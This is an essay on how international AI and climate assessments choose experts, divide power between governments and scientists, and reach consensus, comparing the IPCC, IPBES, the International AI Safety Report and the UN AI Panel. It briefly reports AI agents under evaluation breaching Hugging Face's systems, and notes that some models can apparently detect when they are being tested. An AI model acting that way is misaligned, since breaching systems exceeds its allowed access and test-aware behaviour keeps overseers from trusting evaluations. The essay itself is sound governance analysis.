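# Selecting experts and reaching consensus in international assessments of AI risk

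## How climate, biodiversity and AI assessments are organised

An international scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research, written by a group of experts to tell governments what that research shows. The experts run no new experiments, but judge how reliable published findings are and record where researchers agree, where they disagree and what nobody has studied yet. Climate change has had a standing body for this work since 1988, and biodiversity since 2012. Advanced artificial intelligence now has two: the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), whose members took office in February 2026.

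Governments want assessments that review many studies because individual studies can reach different conclusions. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), for example, compared two findings on AI and jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel reasonably took the gap as evidence that one technology can have different effects under different institutions. Another group of economists might have put more weight on timing, or on how each study measured exposure, which would have given a labour minister a different idea of what to do. Whoever writes an assessment makes hundreds of such choices and can tilt the result without stating anything false. Much of the procedure around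 assessments exists to limit that power.

### One IPCC report, step by step

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the oldest procedure of the four bodies, and critics often judge the newer bodies against it. Its 2007 volume on climate impacts, part of its fourth full assessment, illustrates the scale of the procedure.

An IPCC assessment begins with scoping. The member governments meet in a plenary, decide to produce another assessment and elect the Bureau, the scientists who will lead the work. Experts draw up an outline at a scoping meeting, and the governments then approve it. The outline is only a list of chapter titles with bullet points under each, but the authors follow it for years. The 2007 volume took two scoping meetings and had 20 chapters.

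Governments then nominate authors, usually through an official in the national meteorological office or environment ministry, and the Bureau selects from the nominees. According to *Understanding the IPCC* (2026), a guide from the Canadian climate research consortium Ouranos, all the authors are volunteers, and the selection has to take account of scientific skill and also cover a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic perspectives. Coordinating lead authors are responsible for a whole chapter, and lead authors for part of one. The IPCC's factsheet on its organisation (2024) also lists contributing authors, who supply expertise on narrower topics, and chapter scientists, usually people early in their careers, who check facts and references. The 2007 volume had 176 lead authors and 232 contributing authors.

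Drafting and review alternate. Outside experts comment on the first draft. The second goes to experts and governments at the same time, along with a draft of the summary for policymakers, the only part most readers will see. Authors must answer each comment in writing, and review editors check that they have dealt with the comments properly (IPCC factsheet on review, 2024). For the 2007 volume, 1,181 expert reviewers and 41 governments sent more than 40,000 comments. The procedure in the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* makes all comments and replies public once a report is complete, so outsiders can trace how a disputed sentence reached its final wording.

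Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary, then meet to approve it line by line. They accept the full report as a whole. In a factsheet on approval, the IPCC (2024) defends the approval step as a dialogue between a report's writers and its future users, and as a source of the report's authority. Hughes, whose interviews with IPCC participants go back to 2010, observes in *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* that governments take part at every stage except writing the report.

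### The four bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess the science of climate change, its effects and the possible responses. It has completed six rounds of assessment reports, along with special reports on narrower subjects, and governments use the results as the accepted knowledge base for the UN climate negotiations. All 195 member governments may attend the plenary, but according to Hughes only half regularly do, and about a quarter could count as engaged in the work, an estimate based on a 2009 IPCC document.

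The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) dates from 2012 and does much the same for research on nature as the IPCC does for research on climate. Its best-known report is its 2019 global assessment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, puts the IPBES cycle at three years and the IPCC's at six to seven.

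After the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the AI Safety Report. No plenary of governments oversees it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. It had a writing team of over 30 people within a wider group of more than 100 experts, and an Expert Advisory Panel with representatives of 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The representatives gave technical feedback, but the writers kept "full discretion" over the content. The writers also narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped matters such as copyright and environmental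 impact, partly to complement the UN AI Panel. The team had already issued two shorter Key Updates in autumn 2025 because one report a year was too slow for the field, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. During the negotiations, developing countries had wanted a larger role for governments than richer countries would accept. The Panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They first met on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and released their preliminary report on 1 July,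 after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Their first thematic brief, a short report on one urgent matter, followed in September. The full annual report is due in time for the next meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that the Panel serves, which will be held in New York in May 2027.

| | Who commissions | Who picks the authors | Who reviews | Who approves |
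|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Member governments in plenary | The Bureau, from nominations | Outside experts and governments | Governments: the summary line by line, the full report as a whole |
| IPBES | Member governments in plenary | A panel of scientists that the plenary elects, from nominations | Outside experts and governments | Governments, much as in the IPCC |
| AI Safety Report | UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit | UK government chose the chair, who leads the writing team | Outside experts, Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, companies, civil society groups | No government; the chair has final responsibility |
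| UN AI Panel | UN General Assembly | General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | The members themselves for the preliminary report; wider consultation to follow | The members, by "broad consensus": none has to endorse every point |

The two AI bodies are less separate than they appear in the table. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both members of the UN AI Panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report. The Panel also cites that report repeatedly, including for its central idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for solid evidence may get it too late to act. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

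Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had proposed dividing the work more sharply between a broad UN process, which would take several years per cycle and address the priorities of many stakeholders, and a separate body of independent scientists, which would report every year on the risks of advanced AI alone. They thought a purely technical, scientist-led process inside the UN would combine the drawbacks of both, since it might dilute the treatment of risk and still lack the legitimacy of the UN's universal membership. The UN AI Panel looks fairly close to what they warned against, although the General Assembly's vote on its members gives it some of that legitimacy.

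### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

In a 2003 article on science and sustainable development, David Cash and colleagues set out three tests that have since become standard for assessments. An assessment is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. It is legitimate if the people with a stake in it see the process as fair and respectful of their differing values and interests. It is relevant (the article's term is "salience") if it bears on the decisions its users face. They also found that trying to strengthen one of these qualities usually weakens the others somewhat.

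The UN AI Panel's first thematic brief shows the trade-off between speed and review. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Panel released the brief in an "advance unedited version" to reach world leaders as they gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is dated 21 September. The brief was highly relevant, but thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out in his Council on Foreign Relations article, and governments had no formal part in approving the text. An IPCC-style review would have addressed both weaknesses, but it would have delayed the brief until long after the leaders' meeting.

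### Three senses of bias

People who call an assessment biased may mean that the wrong people wrote it, that the text is slanted, or that the text looks as though it might be slanted. Each complaint requires different evidence and a different remedy.

Bias in who takes part is the easiest kind to measure. At the IPCC's first session in 1988, eight countries supplied 61% of the 90 government representatives. The working groups already had their mandates and work plans when a committee began work on broadening participation. The IPCC has paid for some developing-country participation since 1989, but Hughes's review of later research reports that authors from developing countries still have less influence over the content and that their colleagues see them as less credible. Part of the imbalance arises before any committee selects experts, because richer countries fund more research and so more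 of their research is available to assess.

An assessment's text can therefore be biased even when its membership is well balanced. The UN AI Panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, and critics objected to its first report within days. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the report's definition of AI, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who design and train them. This criticism goes too far if applied to the whole report. The Panel wrote elsewhere in it that decisions about training data, safeguards and release are made inside private firms, and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that traces harm to design and deployment decisions. The criticism of the definition has more force because other documents may reuse it, just as the Panel's own wording echoes earlier definitions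 from the OECD and the EU's AI Act.

The appearance of bias is a separate matter. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the Panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and had not published individual members' declarations of interests. The Panel's rules require members to disclose their interests, but readers of the report cannot see those disclosures. Tucker and colleagues said explicitly that none of this is evidence of capture, but that outsiders cannot tell whether it has occurred. That is a real problem for a body that governments will consult only if they trust it, even if every member is scrupulous.

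### Where AI differs from climate

AI assessors have copied much from the IPCC, and some of it fits their subject badly, partly because the research is younger. The IPCC's 2007 volume on climate impacts alone cited over 8,000 peer-reviewed publications, while the UN AI Panel's preliminary report has 386 references, many of them preprints or company documents. The Panel had only three months, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but its members also listed areas where they could not yet draw confident conclusions even with more time, including AI's effect on labour markets and the effectiveness of existing instruments for governing AI.

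AI also changes while an assessment is being written. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The UN AI Panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend held for the six years of a short IPCC cycle, even the slower rate would mean ten doublings between the outline and the published report. Climate scientists revise their estimates too, but the atmosphere remains recognisably the same from a report's first draft to its last.

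AI assessments also differ from climate assessments in who holds the evidence. Climate researchers work largely from public temperature records and satellite data, which no oil company controls. In AI, private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and they know things about those systems that nobody outside does. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Unlike anything in climate science, some models can apparently detect when someone is testing them, which makes even tests run in good faith harder to interpret.

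Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of inconsistency for warning against relying on developers' assessments of their own products while basing its own claims about capability on evidence from developers or groups close to them. This is somewhat harsh, because the task-length figure comes from METR, a non-profit research group, and many of the benchmark scores come from Epoch AI, another research organisation, and neither builds the models in question. Still, outside testers can examine only what companies let them access, and the Panel did not explain how it corrected for this.

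Expertise, like the evidence, is concentrated in industry. Four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members have their main job at large US technology firms, by Oweke's count for the Council on Foreign Relations. Bengio and colleagues list 18 industry reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An assessment that excluded industry experts would lose some of the people who know the systems best, but if it includes them, it has to show that they did not shape the findings to suit their employers.

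## Setting the mandate and the role of governments

Governments that commission an assessment have to decide how much control to keep before anyone chooses the experts. Tony Oweke warns in a Council on Foreign Relations article that an assessment can lose its scientific credibility if governments are heavily involved, and that its findings can become irrelevant to policy if it is completely isolated from them. In practice, governments settle the matter through procedure, by deciding who sets the scope, writes the rules, chooses the leaders and runs the secretariat. Each of these jobs brings some influence over what the experts write.

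### Three positions for governments

| | Sets the scope | Writes the rules | Chooses the leaders | Runs the secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing plenary (IPCC, IPBES) | Governments, who approve each report's outline | Governments in plenary | Governments, by election | A small permanent staff; in the IPCC, separate units support the authors |
| Chair with an advisory panel (AI Safety Report) | The Bletchley mandate, as the chair and writers interpret it | UK government | UK government appointed the chair | The UK's AI Security Institute |
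| Appointed panel (UN AI Panel) | General Assembly, in broad terms; members choose the topics | The members | The members, by election | The UN's technology office, with staff from other UN bodies |

In the IPCC and IPBES, governments in plenary write the rules, including those on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. The IPCC's plenary meets twice a year and decides by consensus, though a government that disagrees can ask to have its view recorded. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a 2025 study for the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, Hughes sees a practical benefit in this work, because officials who comment on drafts and prepare a national position learn the science and come to regard the result as partly their own.

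That sense of ownership can also make governments wary. They collectively approved the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, but later that year the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the UN climate conference from officially recognising it. According to a 2024 article by Hughes, the four feared that their approval of the report would look like endorsing the 1.5°C goal.

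The AI Safety Report gives governments a smaller role. The UK government appointed the chair, published the principles and procedures for the first edition, and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute. Other governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel can only advise. This arrangement is fast. Bengio's team published an interim report six months after the Bletchley summit, whereas the UN panel's preliminary report came almost two years after the UN decided to create the panel. But the AI Safety Report depends heavily on one host country, and a government that objects to the text can do little except complain or withdraw its nominee.

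Governments appointed the members of the UN AI Panel and then largely left them to run it. Under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They set up their own working groups and issue thematic briefs as they see fit. As UN "experts on mission", they have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The co-chairs appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year to report on the work and "hear views", and they present the annual report at the Global Dialogue. Governments can comment on both occasions but cannot change the text.

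Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments might filter what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes. The disclaimer in the Panel's preliminary report largely resolves this by giving the members full discretion over the content. They also asked whether the Panel sets its own agenda, which is harder to settle. In the same report, the Panel wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but the resolution contains no procedure for setting them. It is therefore unclear whether one government could ask for a brief, or whether the members could refuse.

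### Politics before the first draft

Hughes, who has studied the IPCC since 2008, thinks the decisions at the start of an assessment cycle are as political as the final session, where governments argue over the wording of the summary. Accounts of political interference in the IPCC usually concern that final session.

Elections to the Bureau are one example. Each of the IPCC's three working groups has two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, who lead the group's report. Each pair has a technical support unit of five to ten people, who coordinate hundreds of authors and write guidance for them. The developed-country co-chair's government pays for the unit, and historically that co-chair's institution housed nearly all of the support. Hughes concludes that, as a result, the scientific visions and research networks of developed-country co-chairs came to dominate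 the reports, although the IPCC has lately made more effort to support co-chairs from developing countries. Governments therefore have good reason to want their own candidates elected. WikiLeaks documents revealed how the United States manoeuvred to get its candidate elected co-chair for the reports published in 2013 and 2014.

Governments also dispute the timetable and the outline, which determines the questions authors can address. When they met in Bulgaria in July 2024, they had still not agreed on when to publish the seventh cycle's reports. Any report published after 2028 would miss the second global stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement, so the dispute over dates was also about whether negotiators would have the science for that review. In the article that Aberystwyth University republished, Hughes attributes these disputes to the IPCC's success, arguing that governments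 contest its reports because the reports now matter in negotiations.

Hughes draws on more than 40 interviews, a survey of authors and direct observation of IPCC meetings. They are good evidence that governments compete over early decisions, but weaker evidence of how much a different co-chair or outline would have changed any particular finding.

An AI body that does without government approval of its text will still face these early contests, because somebody has to rank the topics. Tucker and colleagues could not tell how the UN AI Panel had ranked them. They noticed that the preliminary report covers frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more fully than the harms and inequalities of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The members may well have had good reasons for it. But governments debate and approve an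 IPCC outline before drafting begins, and the Panel gave readers no comparable account of how it chose its priorities.

### How governments negotiated the UN AI Panel

In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the Panel, and in January 2025 they began to negotiate its terms. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes the two bodies in the first draft, dated 19 March. The General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people, who would serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General would appoint a separate committee of 20 experts to oversee the reports, and would choose its two chairs. By August, negotiators had merged the two bodies into one panel of 40 that elects its own leaders.

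The main dispute was over how much influence governments should have. According to Oweke, developing countries asked for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke's account comes from the developing countries' side, but the public statements are consistent with it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a press summary of the session that adopted the resolution, reports that Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, stressed sovereignty and said they had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. Both sides agreed that the Panel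 needed protection from large technology companies.

Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, and the resolution they adopted does not explain how the UN AI Panel should decide its rules of procedure. Oweke calls it a vague text born of political expediency. In the IPCC and IPBES, governments write the rules and a bureau administers them. The Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write and administer the rules, and most of the 40 members had little experience of UN procedure when they started.

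The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have filled the gap by its first report. On 1 July 2026, the menu of its website listed the report, the members, a timeline, frequently asked questions and a page of resources, but no rules of procedure. A week later, Tucker and colleagues were still calling for a published method explaining how the members weigh evidence, what counts as consensus and how they treat minority views. This is the easiest of the Panel's problems to fix, since its members can adopt and publish rules without asking any government. But if the rules appear only after a controversial finding, they will look as though the Panel wrote them to defend it.

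The resolution had passed without a vote, but the appointment of the Panel's members was put to one. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. More than a third of the UN's member states did not vote. The US delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. The Panel cannot dictate anything, because its reports may not prescribe policy. But the United States objected to the UN's involvement as such, so a different balance between governments and experts would probably not have met its objection.

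A later vote was much closer. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee backed a draft resolution on AI governance over American and EU objections, with 79 countries in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The text appears to be the Russian draft on support for the Panel and the Global Dialogue that the legal news agency РАПСИ covered in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The 57 votes against should not all be read as opposition to the Panel, since the EU had welcomed its creation and may have objected to the draft's sponsor or wording. Even so, the Panel is now being drawn into disputes that its members did not start and cannot settle.

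### The exclusion of military AI

During the summer of 2025, negotiators tightened the Panel's restriction to non-military AI over successive drafts of the resolution. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. The third draft, released on 24 June, added an explicit statement that the resolution itself covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The wording of the United Nations' third draft still left some room for argument, because a limit on what a resolution "focuses on" need not bind the experts it appoints. The United Nations' fourth draft, of 17 July, removed this ambiguity by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel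 and the Dialogue", and the final text kept those words.

The limit appears in the resolution's preamble, not its numbered decisions, but the Panel treats it as binding. Its preliminary report leaves out military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. It does list the use of these technologies by non-State actors among the subjects that need more evidence. The Panel can therefore assess whether AI helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it helps an army do so, although the model and much of the research might be the same in both cases.

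The exclusion probably made agreement easier, and it spares the Panel a subject on which governments would share little information. But a government that took the Panel's list of risks as complete would miss some of the most serious uses of the technology, and the members cannot fill that gap with a thematic brief.

### Who runs the secretariat

Staff can have a lot of influence on an assessment, as the IPCC's technical support units show. These units work with the authors, whereas the IPCC limits the influence of its central secretariat by keeping it out of the writing. The secretariat's staff of about 15, based at the World Meteorological Organization's headquarters in Geneva, organise meetings, manage the trust fund and publicise the reports.

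Governments wanted the UN to give the AI Panel only administrative and logistical help. Oweke reports that UN agencies with overlapping AI mandates compete for shrinking donor money, and that some lobby governments or interpret the rules to suit themselves. Member states therefore did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and hoped to draw on the wider group of UN bodies that work on AI. In the final text, however, the UN General Assembly neither named that office nor ruled it out. It only asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" from across the UN system, within existing resources.

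The office got the job, and its head, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat. The preliminary report lists eight more of the office's staff, who handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. The other UN bodies, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN human rights office, supplied nine rapporteurs. In its *FAQ*, the United Nations describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The same answer also allows for "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is more than the logistics that governments had in mind.

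Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the Panel's scientific work and the technology office, because the office has its own policy mandate. A partial firewall already exists. Three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft the preliminary report, and they answered to the Panel, not the office, on matters of substance. But they had to follow the office's timelines and share their work with it, so the office could see the text while the members were still working on it. Nothing in the public record suggests that the office used this access to influence the findings. However, it also raises the Panel's money and handles its publicity, and a body that wants to look independent would do better to give at least the fundraising to someone else.

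Governments will soon be able to revisit these arrangements. Under the resolution, they may decide on the Panel's continuation during a review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates to September 2027. The Panel's first full annual report will appear about four months earlier. Members who serve in a personal capacity may not care much whether the Panel continues, but the co-chairs and the secretariat probably do, and they will know that the governments reading the report are about to decide. Power over renewal gives governments a less precise way to influence the report than line-by-line approval, and its effects can't be seen in the text.

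### Other designs

In 2024, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues set out a two-track proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, in which national AI safety institutes could play a leading part in the narrower, scientific track. A similar arrangement has emerged, although nobody adopted the plan. The AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is in the British institute, covers the narrower track. The UN AI Panel covers the broader range of subjects, but it also reports every year and gives much of its attention to frontier risks, so the two overlap more than the Carnegie researchers intended.

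The argument for separate tracks has grown stronger since the divided vote of November 2026, because the AI Safety Report could continue if the UN process stalled. But the institutes are themselves government bodies, mostly in richer countries, and a report that depended on them would give developing countries even less of the influence they sought in 2025. Separation also gives little protection against shared errors while Bengio helps to lead both bodies.

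Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that researchers should take on part of the task. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, with over 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani thinks the AI Safety Report synthesises evidence well, but argues that no institution forms a consensus among scientists on AI policy. He considers the government summits that began at Bletchley too political to do this. The US vice president discussed the full range of AI risks at the 2023 summit, while a different vice president told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead. Bommasani recommends that NeurIPS start with small pilots modelled on IPCC practice. He wrote most of the paper before the UN AI Panel existed, and he leaves the Panel aside in a footnote because its function was still unclear.

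Bommasani is right that a summary of the literature differs from an agreement among researchers, and a conference could find out what thousands of specialists think far more easily than a panel of 40 could. His case is weaker on legitimacy. He considers a process legitimate if its participants are scientists and any scientist can easily take part. Cash and colleagues ask whether everyone with a stake in an assessment sees it as fair. A labour ministry in Nairobi has no obvious reason to feel bound by a consensus of machine-learning researchers, many of whom know little about labour markets.

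The other difficulty is industry influence. Bommasani acknowledges that companies are prominent among NeurIPS attendees, leaders and funders, and suggests managing this as the conference manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But peer review relies on finding reviewers with no stake in the paper, and people without a stake are much harder to find when the question is how to regulate the companies that employ or fund a large part of the field. A NeurIPS survey of expert opinion would be useful evidence for an assessment, but a poor substitute for one.

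By contrast, Morse and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, propose a separate advisory council of 40 countries, elected by the General Assembly. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report, with the help of four working groups. The council would approve the experts and the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Any country on the council could add a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of the council could change the wording against the experts' wishes. The model comes from bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 countries approves updates to safety standards.

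The footnotes are a good idea because they let a government record its disagreement without holding up everyone else, which the IPCC's need for consensus makes difficult. The voting rule is riskier than it looks. If all 40 countries voted, 27 could rewrite a finding and 14 could refuse to approve the report. In the extreme case, the seats would mirror the UN's membership and the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28 of them, enough to amend the text alone. But Morse and colleagues would reserve some seats for each region and expect the leading AI countries to be on the council, and the bloc does not always vote together. Deadlock seems more plausible. In the committee vote of November 2026, the winning side had only 58% of the votes cast for or against, and a council split in similar proportions could neither amend nor approve a report.

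The IPCC's consensus rule slows its work, but it also prevents a majority from imposing a sentence on a determined minority. A safer version of the Oxford design would keep the council and the footnotes but drop the power to amend the text. Developing countries would then have the formal link they asked for, and the experts would still control the text.

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the United Nations University, focuses more on what allows a scientific body to last than on votes. Its most instructive example is the scientific committee on atomic radiation, which the UN set up in 1955, before the IPCC existed. The committee still assesses the sources and effects of radiation for the General Assembly. Its 31 member countries each nominate experts, its money comes from the UN's regular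 budget, and it leaves the setting of safety standards to other organisations. The brief attributes the committee's nearly seven decades of authority to its founding by the General Assembly, its stable funding and its clear reporting lines, and says that separating assessment from regulation has kept it neutral. The drawbacks it lists are that most countries have no seat and that the committee can be slow to respond to new issues.

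One case cannot show which of these features mattered most, and radiation is a much more settled subject than AI. The UN AI Panel already reports directly to the General Assembly and has no regulatory role, which are two of the features. It lacks the secure budget, because the resolution provides only for existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Governments could give it regular funding at the 2027 review, which would make it less dependent on a few donors but would also expose it to the UN's budget negotiations. The largest contributor to the UN budget is the United States, one of the two countries that voted against appointing the Panel's members.

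## Nominating and selecting the experts

Governments can influence who writes an assessment even when they give up control over its text. They nominate most of the IPCC's candidates and voted on the members of the UN AI Panel, and one government appointed the chair who chose the writers of the AI Safety Report. Each method favours some people and discourages others before anyone compares their qualifications.

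### How each body selects

The IPCC's secretariat asks governments and observer organisations to nominate experts and gives them about three months to do so. An official in each country, known as the focal point, gathers the names. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told the climate news site Carbon Brief that some governments forward every CV they receive, while others make their own selection first. In a few countries, he said, candidates have to be "friendly" to the government (Tandon, 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*).

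The support units of the three working groups then sort the nominees. According to Hughes's *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, they use measures such as citation counts and the h-index, which rises with the number of a researcher's well-cited papers. The co-chairs and other Bureau members build chapter teams that cover every bullet point of the outline, while seeking a balance of region, gender and previous IPCC experience. Each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The full Bureau must approve the lists. For the fifth assessment, it sent the physical science group back to reconsider its geographical balance. Nominees who are not chosen receive an invitation to review the drafts.

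Candidates learn to use this system to their advantage. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst in Paris with French and Algerian citizenship, first applied through the French focal point, who warned her that the competition would be extremely tough. On French advice and with French support, she had the Algerian focal point submit her application instead, and the Bureau selected her. This broke no rules, and she appeared well qualified, but the expert Algeria had nominated lived and worked in France.

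At IPBES, a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects the authors. The plenary elects the panel's 25 members, five from each UN region. Organisations other than governments can also nominate authors, but their nominees may fill no more than a fifth of the places. This limit protects governments' influence over the author list, but it also makes selection harder for researchers whose own government is hostile or doesn't answer. Nomination by another organisation is their best alternative, and IPCC candidates use it fairly often.

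The UN AI Panel let people apply directly. Candidates had until 31 October 2025 to submit a CV and a form completed in English. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and an interdisciplinary perspective. It promised geographical and gender balance, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees could not apply, and the position is unpaid. There were more than 2,600 candidates. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed them. The United Nations says reviewers judged expertise first and then considered balance. It does not appear to have published a shortlist or said how many members governments had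 nominated.

The General Assembly then voted on all 40 names at once. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, who has a senior post at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39, and it abstained. A single vote on a full list lets governments approve the membership but gives them little power to shape it. Separate votes would have let them remove a doubtful candidate, but would also have encouraged them to bargain over each other's experts.

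The chair of the AI Safety Report has more freedom in choosing experts than anyone in the other three bodies. Under the first report's procedures, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio appointed both the writers and the senior advisers. The secretariat handled recruitment, and both it and the Expert Advisory Panel could advise him on the mix of experts, but he made the final decision.

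Some of the first writers were recruited through a public advertisement. *Call for applications*, published by Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, offered one to two weeks of paid work in March 2024, with each writer drafting one to ten pages. Applicants needed to be close to finishing a PhD or have equivalent experience, and could not work for a commercial company. By comparison, an IPCC lead author does several months of unpaid work over a cycle lasting years. The 2026 edition seems to have had no similar advertisement. It names its writers and their employers but does not explain how Bengio found them.

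### Selection rates

For its sixth assessment, the IPCC received 2,858 nominations from 105 countries and chose 721 authors, about 25%. The UN AI Panel accepted 40 of more than 2,600 applicants, about 1.5%. Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of seats, since the UN would have accepted about 28% if it had needed 721 people from the same pool.

The pools also differ. Most IPCC nominees have already passed through a focal point, and some have survived a national competition, whereas anyone could apply to the UN with little effort. A low selection rate may therefore mean that a body chose from many excellent people, or only that applying was easy. No rate can be calculated for the AI Safety Report because nobody has published how many people Bengio considered.

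The UK forwarded all 154 of its applicants for the fifth assessment, and 63 people from British institutions became authors. If all 63 were among those applicants, the UK success rate was 41%, compared with roughly a quarter for all nominees. British candidates may have been stronger, better known to the people choosing authors, or both, but the rate alone is not enough to tell. Five institutions, led by the Met Office and the University of Exeter, supplied 32 of the 63 authors.

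The selection rate leaves out countries that nominate nobody, and better judgement by the Bureau cannot help scientists who are never nominated. In an IPCC survey about the fourth assessment, half of the focal points in developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states) said they had nominated no authors, while more than 90% of those in developed countries had nominated someone. Only 38 of 194 governments replied, and as Hughes points out, those were probably the more engaged ones, so the true share of focal points that nominated nobody may well have been higher.

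### Who becomes an IPCC author

The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, had about 100 authors. Eight were women, none of whom worked on the physical science volume, and 11% of all authors worked in the global south. Carbon Brief defines the global south as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Japan, and the Pacific islands. By the sixth assessment, more than a third of authors were women and 38% worked in the global south. The seventh assessment, due by 2029, has over 660 authors. *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) found that 42% of them work in the global south, the highest share for any full assessment, and that 46% are women.

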